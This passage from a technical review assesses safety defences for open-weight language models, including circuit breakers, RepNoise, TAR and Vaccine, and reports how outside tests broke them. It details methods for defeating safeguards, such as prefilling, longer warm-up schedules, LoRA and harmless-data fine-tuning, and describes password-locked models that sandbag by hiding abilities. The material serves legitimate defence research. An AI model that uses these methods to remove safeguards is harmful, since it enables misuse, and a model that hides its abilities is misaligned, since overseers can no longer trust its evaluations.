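| None | 12.4% | 1.2% | 57.8% | 4.9% |
| Computer-optimised text added to the request | 44.5% | 2.5% | 88.7% | 11.2% |
| Prefilling | 84.9% | 3.3% | 95.0% | 4.9% |
| Optimised input vectors | 80.4% | 9.6% | 92.1% | 15.7% |
| Shifting activations while the model runs | 91.2% | 8.7% | 73.7% | 6.2% |
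| Average of all ten conditions | 38.1% | 3.8% | 76.7% | 9.8% |

The prefilling result best illustrates the difference from ordinary refusal training. When the attacker supplied the first words of a compliant answer, the original Llama continued the answer in 85% of cases and the circuit-broken version did so in 3%. In one example, the circuit-broken model's activations began to diverge from the original's while it was still processing the supplied words.

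The training had little effect on general ability. Llama's average over six ability tests fell from 68.8 to 68.3, and Mistral's stayed at 65.4. In a sample of 500 ordinary requests, Llama refused 6.2%, up from 2.2% before the training. Models trained on harmful examples from one category resisted requests in that category well, but training on a narrow category such as cybercrime carried over less to the others.

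Some of this protection later failed even against attackers who did not change the weights. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) cites two later papers from 2024, one by Schwinn and Geisler and one by Bailey and colleagues, in which stronger versions of the input-vector attack broke circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, so their results don't directly show whether circuit breakers resist an attacker who retrains the model.

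### Three related methods

Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's activations during training and teaches it to respond safely anyway. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) treats the model as two parts: f turns the text x into activations, and g turns activations into an answer. Training then minimises

Σ L(g(f(x) + δ), y), with |δ| ≤ ε

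where y is the desired answer and L is the usual loss for failing to give it. For each example, a search picks the disturbance δ that does most to bring out the harmful answer, within a size limit ε. The loss does not specify where the activations on harmful text should go. It only requires that the model still refuse when something has pushed them off course.

*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) describes refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), which removes the refusal direction, the model's usual signal for refusing, from the model's activations during training. The model is still required to refuse. Removing the direction is essentially what abliteration does to a finished model. Because the refusal direction moves as the model learns, ReFAT recalculates it every four steps.

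Contrastive representation learning (CRL) is closest to circuit breakers, because its loss applies to the activations themselves. TamperBench's first version calls it Triplet, after the triplet loss. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) gives this loss as

L = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

where d is a distance, a is a reference activation, p is an activation that should be similar to it and n is one that should be different. The loss reaches zero only when n is farther from a than p is, by at least the margin m. With distances of 0.3 to p and 0.5 to n, and a margin of 0.4, the loss is 0.2. Moving n out to a distance of 0.7 brings it to zero. Circuit breakers compare each harmful activation only with its own original, whereas CRL arranges activations relative to one another, so that similar texts end up close together and dissimilar ones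 far apart.

### The released models in TamperBench

The developers of all four methods had released defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and Hossain and colleagues tested these with the same nine attacks they used on the undefended models. Each defended model, like every other model in the August 2026 results, had a harmfulness score above 0.74 after at least one attack that stayed within the utility limit.

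CRL averaged 0.85 across the seven malicious attacks, the same as the undefended model. After fine-tuning on harmless book passages, CRL scored 0.26 and the undefended model scored 0.35.

CRL may therefore be useful to a developer whose customers fine-tune the model for honest purposes. Book passages contain nothing that would directly teach the model to process harmful requests as it used to, so it makes sense that CRL's changes survive training on them better than training on harmful data. However, the lead of 0.09 comes from a single defended model, and both scores were measured after fine-tuning. If CRL started with a lower score than the undefended model, some of the lead existed before fine-tuning.

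Without the utility limit, ReFAT lost even more ability than Qwen3-8B did. In the February version, the full fine-tuning run that made it most harmful also cut its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 40% to zero. This loss hardly counts as a successful defence, because other attacks made the same model harmful and left its ability largely intact.

### Why CRL led in February but not in August

The February version of TamperBench named CRL the leading defence of the five it tested, which included TAR, a method built to resist fine-tuning. By August, CRL no longer led under malicious attacks.

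| Measure | Undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct | CRL |
|---|---|---|
| February: average over malicious attacks | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| February: worst case | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| February: requests refused after malicious attacks | 15% | 38% |
| August: average over malicious attacks | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| August: average over harmless fine-tuning | 0.35 | 0.26 |

The scoring alone does not explain the February lead. CRL refused 38% of requests after the malicious attacks, compared with 15% for the undefended model. If both models had answered the remaining requests equally well, the extra refusals alone would have lowered CRL's average from 0.77 to about 0.56, so they explain most of the gap. The second grader also put the averages at 0.77 and 0.52.

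The biggest change was in the strength of the attacks, which used far more harmful data in August. The undefended model's average rose by 0.08 and CRL's by 0.33. The simplest explanation is that CRL slows down an attack but doesn't prevent it. An undefended model is close to its maximum harmfulness after training on a little harmful data, so more data adds little, while a defended model can still become much more harmful.

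The utility limit probably contributed too. The undefended model and CRL both scored 44% on MMLU-Pro in February, so the limit allowed a drop of only 4.4 points, barely more than the standard error of the 140-question sample. When the team allowed a 20% loss instead of 10%, CRL was one of the models whose harmfulness rose by double digits, so some effective attacks had fallen just outside the stricter limit. For August, the team used 560 questions, which halves the standard error. They changed the attacks at the same time, so it isn't possible to say how much each change contributed to CRL's rise.

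The problem was already visible in the February version, where CRL's worst case was only 0.01 below the undefended model's. At least one of the weaker attacks had beaten the defence almost completely, and the average looked good only because other attacks had failed. The less flattering August result is more credible because two members of the TamperBench team, Simko and Jin, had also helped develop CRL.

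### Circuit breakers on a hidden ability

The best evidence that changed activations can withstand fine-tuning comes from research on sandbagging, in which a model hides an ability by deliberately doing badly. Researchers study this with password-locked models, trained to answer correctly when the prompt contains a password and wrongly otherwise. In a harder variant, they add circuit breakers to the lock. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes how a middle band of layers in this variant turns the activations away from their earlier direction whenever the password is absent.

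In August 2026, Le and colleagues tried to recover the hidden ability of a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model. They measured

recovery = (accuracy after the attack − locked accuracy) / (accuracy with the password − locked accuracy)

Fine-tuning recovered all of the ability hidden by the ordinary password lock. On the circuit-broken version, no method tested, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19%. For a model that scores 90% with the password and 10% without it, recovering 19% of the ability would raise the score without the password to about 25%, which is no better than guessing on a test with four options. In such a case, the attack might only have stopped the model from choosing wrong answers on purpose, without giving the attacker any of its knowledge.

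This result appears much better for circuit breakers than anything in TamperBench, but it is hard to tell how strong the fine-tuning attack was because Le and colleagues don't report how much data it used or how long it ran. They included fine-tuning mainly as a comparison for their own method, grafting, which edits activations while the model runs. The same fine-tuning recovered at least 90% of the ability on eleven models with ordinary locks, so the attack works, but ordinary locks are easy to undo. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that a few good demonstrations are often enough. An attack that undoes ordinary locks could fail against circuit breakers while a longer or better-configured one succeeded.

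According to Le and colleagues, however, the earlier paper *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) introduced the combination of password lock and circuit breakers and found that fine-tuning does bring out hidden abilities. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), which also uses models trained this way, describes the extra robustness from circuit breakers as an assumption. The 19% figure also comes from one small model, trained three or four times with different random seeds and tested on 100 questions. It is some evidence that circuit breakers can slow an attacker down, but weaker evidence than TamperBench's searches over many settings.

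Hiding an ability is also different from refusing. An attack on a model that refuses has to make it comply, but a sandbagging model already answers every question, so the attack has to make its answers correct. That may be harder than getting a model that refuses to comply.

Another difference is that the circuit breakers in the locked model disrupt the processing of every question that comes without the password, including easy school science, whereas in a safety-trained model they are supposed to disrupt only harmful text. Someone who fine-tunes the safety-trained model can build on its intact handling of closely related harmless subjects, since explaining how to make a poison takes much of the same chemistry and grammar as explaining how to make a medicine. This could make circuit breakers easier to undo when they protect refusals, though nobody has compared the two cases directly.

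How much ability an attack appears to recover also depends on the test. Le and colleagues applied grafting to a circuit-broken model released by Hofstätter and colleagues. Grafting seemed to recover 89% of the hidden ability when they checked only which answer letter the model preferred. But much of the model's free-form text was incoherent, and recovery fell to 35% when they counted only coherent output. The StrongREJECT requests in TamperBench call for written answers, and garbled answers would get low scores for specificity and convincingness. TamperBench's high scores therefore suggest that fine-tuning made the defended models write coherent harmful text again.

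### Whether changed activations survive further training

Circuit breakers could plausibly withstand fine-tuning for a while. The prefilling results suggest that much of an ordinary Llama's refusal depends on the first few words of its answer, because the model usually continues a harmful answer once someone else has started it. Fine-tuning may then have to change little more than how an answer begins. In a circuit-broken model, a compliant opening isn't enough, because the activations are disrupted again as the harmful answer continues. The attacker has to prevent that disruption throughout the answer, which should take more examples or more training.

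That would explain why CRL did well against the weaker attacks and badly against the stronger ones. It is less clear that circuit breakers themselves delayed the attacks much. In February, Hossain and colleagues credited only CRL and TAR with reducing harmfulness after the attacks, even though the attacks were weak enough that a delay from circuit breakers could have shown up.

Le and colleagues found a second source of resistance, but it doesn't carry over to fine-tuning. They computed a fixed correction that restored the locked model's activations almost exactly along the direction that controlled the lock. It recovered none of the ability, because the downstream layers applied the rerouting again each time the model ran and undid the correction. An attacker who fine-tunes the model can change the weights that do the rerouting.

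The argument against lasting protection is that a fine-tuning attack makes harmful answers more probable by whatever internal route works. In the two-dimensional example, where the defence has moved the harmful activation from (3, 4) to (4, −3), further training can either turn it back towards (3, 4) or teach the later layers to produce the same answer from (4, −3). The first route looks especially easy in Llama 3 8B. Zou and colleagues trained only layers 0 to 20, so the later layers are unchanged and can presumably still turn the original activations into text.

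The harmful knowledge also remains in the model. Le and colleagues describe the ability in their circuit-broken model as gated rather than destroyed. With the password, the model scored within four points of the original, and removing the small matrices that did the rerouting restored the ordinary lock. An attacker who downloads a model with those matrices merged into its weights can't simply remove them. But a fine-tuning attack only has to restore access to the chemistry or programming knowledge the model already has.

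Circuit-breaker training is also short, at 150 steps of 16 examples, or at most 2,400 examples from each set. That is the same order of magnitude as the 1,350 harmful examples in the August attacks. The comparison is only a rough guide, because undoing a change can take more or less training than making it, but it gives no reason to expect circuit breakers to resist thousands of steps of harmful training.

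None of these four methods checks during training how the model would behave after an attacker had updated its weights, so any resistance to fine-tuning is a side effect. The rerouting loss is zero once the new activation is at right angles to the old one, whether an attacker would need five steps or five thousand to reverse the change. CRL's margin requires more distance between activations, which may be why it held out longer, but more distance doesn't necessarily make the change harder to reverse. Latent adversarial training and ReFAT train against an attacker who disturbs the activations but leaves the weights unchanged.

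## RepNoise and TAR, two defences built against fine-tuning

Unlike circuit breakers and related methods, RepNoise and TAR, both from 2024, are forms of tamper-resistant training, designed to withstand an attacker who downloads the weights and fine-tunes them. Both teams reported strong resistance, but by December 2024 outside testers had broken both defences with small changes to the attacks. TAR still scored slightly better than an undefended model in some 2026 tests, though probably more because the TAR model gives poor answers than because it refuses.

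### How RepNoise works

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, start from evidence that ordinary safety training leaves harmful knowledge in the model and only routes around it. RepNoise tries to remove the information from the model's activations in every layer. It minimises

L = ℓ_stability + α × ℓ_noise − β × ℓ_ascent

The first term is the usual prediction loss on harmless text, which keeps the model useful. The last is the same loss on harmful answers, but with a minus sign, so training raises it and makes those answers less probable. The middle term measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random noise. If they were pure noise, they would carry no information about which harmful text the model was reading, so the later layers could not use them to produce an answer. Circuit breaker training is less demanding, since it only turns each activation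 away from its original direction.

The team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful questions and answers, at three learning rates. A classifier then rated the harmfulness of the model's answers from 0 to 1. TamperBench uses a different score, StrongREJECT.

| Model | After 1,000 examples | After 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.47–0.74 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Extra refusal training | 0.75–0.76 | 0.74–0.76 |
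| RepNoise without the noise term | 0.26–0.77 | 0.70–0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.08–0.11 | 0.12–0.13 |
| Untrained network with random weights | 0.46–0.49 | 0.82–0.86 |

The extra training to refuse 10,000 harmful requests gave the model no protection against fine-tuning. Nearly all the protection came from the noise term.

In the last row, a network with no prior training scored 0.82 or more by imitating the training data, so a high rating from this classifier doesn't require useful answers. This result also makes RepNoise's scores look suspiciously low, because a model that had only lost its harmful knowledge should learn to imitate the data at least as well as an untrained network. RepNoise's lower scores suggest that something was obstructing the training itself, and an attacker may be able to remove it.

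### How TAR works

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks before release. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) used it to make two versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The main version suppresses hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and the other protects the model's refusal of harmful requests.

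The main version begins with a step much like RepNoise, which pushes activations on hazardous text towards fixed random vectors. On its own, this step cut accuracy on the biology questions in WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, from 70.5% to 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning brought it back to an average of 61.6%. The second stage is meant to prevent that recovery. It looks for weights θ that minimise

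λ_TR × E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, and E averages over the attacks in the training set. L_TR is high when the attacked model is unsafe, and L_retain is high when the unattacked model has lost general ability. The two λs set the balance between these losses. TAR computes the first term on attack(θ), where ordinary safety training would use θ.

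One step of this training, called an outer step, goes as follows.

1. Copy the current weights and pick an attack, for instance fine-tuning on hazardous biology text.
2. Run 64 steps of that attack on the copy. These are the inner steps.
3. Every few inner steps, measure L_TR on hazardous text that the attack hasn't used, work out which change of weights would lower it, and add that change to a running total, g_TR.
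4. Return to the original weights and work out which change would lower L_retain. Call this g_retain.
5. Update the original weights: θ ← θ − η(λ_TR × g_TR + λ_retain × g_retain), where η is the step size.

The main version repeats this 750 times, which comes to about 48,000 simulated attack steps.

Calculating g_TR exactly would require tracing how a small change in θ alters every later inner step, which takes too much computation for a model of this size, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift. Suppose the model has a single weight, θ = 2.0, and the attack moves it to 1.4. At 1.4, the slope of L_TR is −0.5, so a larger weight would make the attacked copy safer. At 2.0, the slope of L_retain is 0.3, so a smaller weight would reduce L_retain. With λ_TR = 4, λ_retain = 1 and η = 0.1, the new weight is 2.0 − 0.1 × (4 × (−0.5) + 0.3) = 2.17. If the next attack also shifts the weight by −0.6,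 it ends at 1.57, which is safer than 1.4. A real attacker with other data or settings will shift the weights differently, so the protection depends on how closely the simulated attacks resemble real ones.

TAR's success depended heavily on the choice of L_TR. The version that worked rewards high entropy, meaning that the attacked model should spread its predictions evenly over its whole vocabulary when it reads hazardous text. With this version, the attacker's loss stayed high through all 64 inner steps. An earlier version maximised the attacker's loss directly, but the model learned to make that loss explode in the first few inner steps, after which the attack recovered. The refusal version of TAR uses a different loss, which rewards the attacked model for still preferring refusals to harmful answers.

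### What TAR's developers reported

The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to 28 attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The revised version reports 26 attacks on the biology model and 24 on each of the other models. These attacks normally last 500 steps, and each is run three times.

| WMDP subject | No defence | TAR before attack | TAR after attack, average | Next-best method after attack |
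|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% |

These are large gaps, and TAR's training included only 64-step attacks. The team also found that training against longer attacks made the resistance last longer, so a developer could in principle extend it by using more computing power.

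The averages overstate how well TAR resists attack, though. Twenty of the 26 biology attacks train on the same dataset with different settings, and only two use LoRA, which an attacker would choose because it largely breaks TAR.

An experiment in the appendix shows how much TAR's resistance depends on the attacks used in its training. A two-phase attack, which uses ordinary and hazardous text in sequence, brought an earlier version of the biology model back to 58.7%. After the team added a similar attack to the training set, the figure was 29.7%. They present this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses. But developers can do so only before release, so an attack that isn't in the training set may still work.

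The refusal version was much less effective. Its attack success rate averaged 63.9% across five attacks using 541 harmful conversations, about nine points below the undefended model's 72.5%. Circuit breakers averaged 84.8%. Before any attack, however, the TAR model answered 31.4% of the harmful requests, about twice the undefended model's 14.7%.

### The retest

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports an outside test of both defences, led by Xiangyu Qi, who also led the 2023 study of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The researchers aimed to use only the kinds of attack that the developers had said their defences could withstand. They tested the released models and, at first, used the developers' own software. The peer-reviewed version was published at the ICLR conference (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025).

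| What changed | RepNoise | TAR, biology version |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the training data, five runs | At two of three learning rates, the worst run was about as harmful as the undefended model | Above 60% on WMDP in the best run of each of three attacks |
| Training software | About as harmful as the undefended model | Attacks succeeded more reliably |
| Learning-rate schedule | Not reported | Most of the accuracy came back in every run |
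| Prompt format, no fine-tuning | Not reported | First release rose from 24% to over 45%; second release unchanged |
| Data without the hazardous material | 100 harmless examples largely restored harmful answers | Ordinary biology text largely restored WMDP accuracy |

Fine-tuning normally uses a random seed to shuffle the training examples, so two runs of the same attack can end differently. RepNoise's original software had shuffling switched off, and every repetition gave the same result. With shuffling on, the scores from five new runs ranged from similar to the published ones to much worse. Only the most successful of the five attacks matters to an attacker who holds the weights. TAR's developers had reported that two of three repeated attacks failed completely and the third reached about 45%.

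Qi and colleagues then replaced each developer's own training program with a widely used one from Hugging Face. With this change, the model defended by RepNoise did no better than the undefended one. The original program may have weakened the attack by computing the loss over the questions and the blank filler at the end of each example as well as over the answers. They also found that 75.3% of RepNoise's test questions appeared in its training and attack data. They repeated the attack with 4,986 new harmful examples and 699 new test questions, and the defended model again did no better than the undefended one.

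**Learning-rate schedule.** The learning rate usually climbs from near zero during the first steps of training, a phase called warm-up. One of the original attacks on TAR had a short warm-up and sometimes failed. A version with a warm-up about three times longer, and a learning rate that tapered off afterwards, recovered most of the hidden knowledge every time.

Changing the prompt format could draw hidden knowledge out of the first release of TAR without any change to its weights. The model scored 24.0% on the biology questions in the developers' plain format. Adding a start-of-text marker to the same prompt raised the score to 39.8%. Accuracy was above 45% when the team used Llama 3's normal chat format and read the whole written answer instead of comparing the probabilities of the four answer letters. The second release stayed between 24% and 28% in every format scored by letter probabilities,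 and it showed no such jump when the team read its written answers.

If a model has lost some knowledge, training on unrelated text shouldn't bring it back. RepNoise failed this check after at most about 50 training steps on 100 harmless examples. These weren't a random sample, since one set taught the model to be obedient and the other came from a method for finding harmless data that weakens safety training. TAR also failed, after training on text that its developers had set aside as safe to keep, but that text came from a collection filtered for biology, so it wasn't entirely unrelated. When the developers fine-tuned on economics, the biology score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%, though their attack was much gentler. Still, neither defence had erased the knowledge it was supposed to remove.

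### Why a gentler start defeats TAR

The learning-rate schedule result also suggests how TAR works. In the attacks that TAR resisted, Qi and colleagues found enormous gradients in the first few steps. They suspect that the resulting large updates damaged the model, so the rest of the attack was training a broken model. With a longer warm-up, the early updates were small, the spike in the loss mostly disappeared, and the loss then fell smoothly to near zero.

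A general result about training explains why smaller steps can help an attacker. For a bowl-shaped loss, *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) shows that a step reliably lowers the loss when the learning rate η is below 2/σ, where σ is the curvature in the steepest direction. For the loss 50θ², σ is 100, so the limit is 0.02, and each step multiplies θ by 1 − 100η. At a learning rate of 0.03, a weight that starts at 1 goes to −2, then 4, then −8, and the loss grows. At 0.005, the weight goes to 0.5, then 0.25, and soon approaches 0, where the loss is lowest. The defended model's real loss is far more complicated, but an attacker can likewise take smaller steps where it is steep.

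Nguyen and colleagues also argue that awkward curvature can't slow an attack for long unless the gradients on harmful data are small. TAR's first gradients are very large, but once the attacker controls them, they lead directly to the knowledge TAR is meant to hide.

### The developers' reply

In the revised paper, Tamirisa and colleagues accept the main findings and trace two of them to their own mistakes. The instruction data used to preserve general ability contained a significant amount of the hazardous material, so training on it led the model to retain some of the knowledge it was meant to hide, at least in chat format. They cleaned the data and retrained the model to produce the second release.

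The other fault was in how the data was shuffled. A standard software component had replaced the random seeds they chose with a default one, so the test attacks presented the data only in orders already used in TAR's training. After correcting this, they saw the same variation at 1,000 steps that the retest had found. They report that resistance still held consistently for about 500 steps, and they reran their main experiments at that length with three seeds each.

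This is a reasonable defence of a smaller claim. TAR was trained against 64-step attacks, so resisting for 500 steps is some achievement, and an older method in the same comparison failed in under 20. But the 500-step tests didn't include the longer warm-up, and the retest that did ran for 1,000 steps, so it is unclear how much of TAR's resistance would survive 500 steps with that warm-up. TAR's developers also report that LoRA remains a weak point at 500 steps.

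### Does TAR resist, or has it lost the ability to answer?

TAR's developers measured the loss of general ability mainly with MMLU, where accuracy on subjects unrelated to the hidden one fell by an average of 10.6 points. The retest covered more kinds of task and found much worse damage. The table gives its results for the second release. Of two prompt formats, it uses the one that gave better scores on the ability tests and the one that gave less harmful answers on the harmful requests.

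| Test | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | With TAR |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Hard reasoning tasks | 56.1% | 24.9% |
| Programming | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered, Sorry-Bench | 22.2% | 32.2% |
| Harmful requests answered, HEx-PHI | 4.3% | 18.8% |

A model can score well on MMLU just by giving the right letter a higher probability than the other three. The other ability tests need written answers, and the TAR model's answers are often strings of unconnected words and code fragments. It produced similar nonsense when asked what microbiology is. Its biology safeguard therefore affected topics far removed from weapons, while its ordinary refusals had become weaker.

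TamperBench, which tests refusals and not hidden knowledge, found the same loss of ability in the TAR model it downloaded. Before any attack, the model scored 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored about 0.45. Eight points of this 27-point gap came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. Hossain and colleagues report that the TAR model's worst-case harmfulness score after attack was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, or about 0.76 instead of 0.88.

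As with the Llama base models, TAR's low harmfulness score of 0.12 may reflect poorer answers rather than more refusals. Poor answers alone could plausibly account for it, although two other defences in the same study cut Llama's MMLU-Pro score even further, to between 0.07 and 0.09, and still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness under the malicious attacks. The utility limit may also help TAR. A model that starts at 0.18 is allowed to lose less than two points, which is about one standard error on a 560-question test, so some effective attacks could have exceeded the limit by chance.

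The team also trained TAR on three models with its default settings. The average score across the malicious attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but didn't improve on the Llama-3-8B base model or Qwen3-8B. TAR helped only slightly, and only on the model its developers had used, so other developers have little reason to adopt it. Tuning its settings helped against a deliberately weakened attack. TAR's developers don't claim that it resists abliteration.

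On this evidence, the released TAR model has mostly lost the ability to answer. Much of this damage is present before any attack, so it affects honest users too, and a developer could get similar protection by releasing a weaker model. TAR's developers would object that damage can be a legitimate defence. They note that when TAR keeps the hazardous knowledge hidden after an attack, the attacked model's general ability is also low, and they regard preserving that ability as the attacker's problem. That would be a fair argument if only attacked models were damaged.

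### Claimed steps and tested steps

Developers often claim that their defences withstand thousands of fine-tuning steps, but outside testers find that they fail sooner, and RepNoise and TAR are typical. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of open-weight risks by Casper and others, which found that the best defences last several hundred steps in outside tests. Casper gives a lower estimate in a separate essay, quoted earlier.

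TAR's developers first claimed that it resisted 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but lowered the figure to about 500 after fixing their own tests. RepNoise's largest published attack ran for about 2,500 steps, and outside researchers broke the defence with no more than that.

The number of steps is a crude measure of an attack's size, because a step can contain any number of examples. The 500-step attacks on TAR mostly used 64 examples per step, or 32,000 in all, counting repeats. The 2,500-step attack on RepNoise used four per step, or 10,000 in all, less than a third as many. A claim such as "resists 500 steps" therefore means little without the amount of data per step, the learning rate and the number of attempts.

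Qi and colleagues suggest modelling such claims on the ratings given to burglary-resistant safes. One common rating certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with a limited set of ordinary tools for 15 minutes. A defence against fine-tuning could carry a similar rating, for a stated budget and a stated range of methods. A rating of several hundred steps would then be accurate but weak, since an attacker can run that many on an 8B model in an afternoon.

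## Newer defences under longer training and other attacks

RepNoise and TAR failed when outside researchers changed small details of the attack. About a dozen other defences have appeared since. In 2026, three groups tested some of them with longer or stronger fine-tuning, or with abliteration, and nearly all of those tested failed. Several did resist weak attacks, which is useful to a fine-tuning service but much less useful to a developer who releases weights.

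### Fifteen defences and two aims

An attacker needs a model that complies with harmful requests and keeps its general ability, so a defence can work by preventing either. In May 2026, Zloczower and colleagues sorted fifteen defences on this basis. Twelve are anchoring defences, which are meant to limit the progress of harmful fine-tuning. The other three are self-destruction defences, under which the model may learn to give harmful answers, but doing so is supposed to wreck its general ability.

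The same survey also groups the defences by what their training protects.

| What the training protects | Anchoring | Self-destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Safe behaviour in a small region around the released model | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote | None |
| Activations on harmful text, by removing information from them | RepNoise, KT-IPA | None |
| The outcome of a short simulated attack | Booster, Antibody, MLAC, TAR, KT-IPA | CTRAP |
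| A link between harmful learning and loss of ability | None | SEAM, SDD |

Each row corresponds to a template for the training loss. All four include a standard safety loss, L_align, which is low when the model refuses harmful requests and handles ordinary ones well. L_c is the loss on ordinary tasks alone, and L_h is the loss on harmful answers, which a fine-tuning attacker tries to lower.

**A protected region.** Vaccine is an example of the template

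L = max L_align(θ + δ) + λL_c(θ), over all δ in Δ

where δ is a disturbance and Δ is the set of disturbances the developer allows for. At each step, training looks for the worst disturbance in the set and teaches the model to refuse in spite of it. Vaccine disturbs the activations in every layer, much as latent adversarial training does, while SAM-unlearning and VAA disturb the weights.

**Removed information.** The template L = L_align − βL_h + αR_purge has the same form as the RepNoise loss in the previous section, with R_purge in place of the noise term.

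**A simulated attack.** Booster follows

L = L_align(θ) + λR(θ′), where θ′ is the model after a simulated attack on θ

Booster simulates an attack as a single harmful training step, and R is how much that step lowers the harmful loss, L_h. If the step takes L_h from 3.0 to 2.6, R is 0.4, and training moves towards weights where the same step would lower L_h by less. For a short step of fixed length, R is roughly the length times the size of the gradient, so Booster in effect shrinks the harmful gradient at the released weights. CTRAP also simulates a harmful step, but it trains the model so that the step makes it answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error token.

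**A coupling.** SEAM follows

L = L_align + L_couple, where L_couple = cos(g_h, g_c)

Here g_h and g_c are the gradients of the harmful loss and the ordinary loss. Suppose g_h = (1, 0) and g_c = (−0.8, 0.6), so their cosine is −0.8. An attacker's training step moves the weights by −ηg_h, which changes the ordinary loss by about −η(g_h · g_c) = +0.8η. Each step that makes harmful answers more likely therefore makes ordinary answers worse. A few steps might not do enough damage, so *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025), the paper that introduced SEAM, adds a term that raises the harmful loss before release. The attacker then needs more steps, which should do more damage to ordinary answers. SDD creates its coupling through data, by training the model to give fluent but irrelevant answers to harmful requests.

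Zloczower and colleagues argue that all four templates share a weakness, because each assumes a limited attacker. Booster makes the harmful gradient small at the released weights, but it does not control the gradient a hundred steps later. The two gradients in SEAM can likewise stop opposing each other once the weights have moved. A developer could simulate longer attacks, but must choose their length before release, and the attacker can then train for longer.

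This is only a reason for suspicion, because training often generalises beyond its examples. TAR, for instance, resisted attacks several times longer than the ones it was trained on. Researchers therefore have to measure how long a defence lasts.

### The 72 runs

Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defences (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to four models: Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr 7B, a chat model built on Mistral 7B. They attacked each defended model at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs, and ran the same attacks on the undefended models. Each attack fine-tuned the model with LoRA for three passes over 9,000 harmful examples, or 3,375 steps.

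They tested the models at 21 points during training. The fine-tuned StrongREJECT grader scored answers to 1,000 new harmful requests. They measured general ability with 600 multiple-choice questions from four tests.

Harmfulness was higher at the end than at release in all 72 runs, by 0.372 on average. That count is less decisive than it sounds, because the rises ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. A defence could also let harmfulness rise and still leave the model much safer than an undefended one.

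On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. In most runs, the defences also did little to delay the rise in harmfulness, which happened during the first pass through the data, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model.

Results on the other models varied more. The table gives four examples at the highest learning rate.

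| Defence and model | Harmfulness score | Ability at release | Ability at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

The attack made Llama 2 with Vaccine both more harmful and more capable. CTRAP worked partly as intended on Zephyr, which lost about 13% of its capability but came nowhere near collapse. Qwen3 with VAA did collapse, to about the level of guessing, although VAA is an anchoring defence and its developers did not design it to do this.

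The experiment may understate how well the defences work. SAM-unlearning was built to remove hazardous biological knowledge, and the team adapted it to refusals. They tuned the settings of four defences but used Booster and CTRAP as they were at the end of training.

Other features make the attack weaker than a real one. It used one dataset and one recipe at three learning rates, while TamperBench searches over 40 settings. It also used only harmful data, which favours self-destruction defences, because a real attacker could mix in ordinary examples to repair the model's ability. The attack still defeated most of the defences, so a determined attacker would probably do at least as well.

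### VAA on Zephyr

VAA (vulnerability-aware alignment) starts with a trial attack to find which safety examples the model forgets first. It then trains the model to refuse while perturbing its weights, focusing more on whichever group of examples the model handles worse. On Zephyr, VAA kept harmfulness at or below 0.069 at all three learning rates, the only clear success among the 24 pairings of defence and model.

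VAA lowered Zephyr's score on the ability tests from 0.664 to 0.425, before any attack. Guessing would score about 0.25 on most of these questions, so the defence removed more than half of the model's lead over guessing. A developer is unlikely to release a model weakened this much.

As with TAR, some of the low harmfulness may therefore come from poor answers. But that probably doesn't explain all of it, because Qwen3 with VAA was even less capable by the end of its attack and still scored 0.241 for harmfulness. The fine-tuned grader gives a single score, so it can't separate refusals from useless answers. Reading a sample of the responses would help to distinguish them.

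The success may also be specific to Zephyr or to this attack. On Llama 3.1, VAA, like the other five defences, ended within 0.013 of the undefended model at the highest learning rate. Each run used one random seed, and Zloczower and colleagues say they can't tell whether VAA on Zephyr would survive a longer attack.

### Defences retrained for TamperBench

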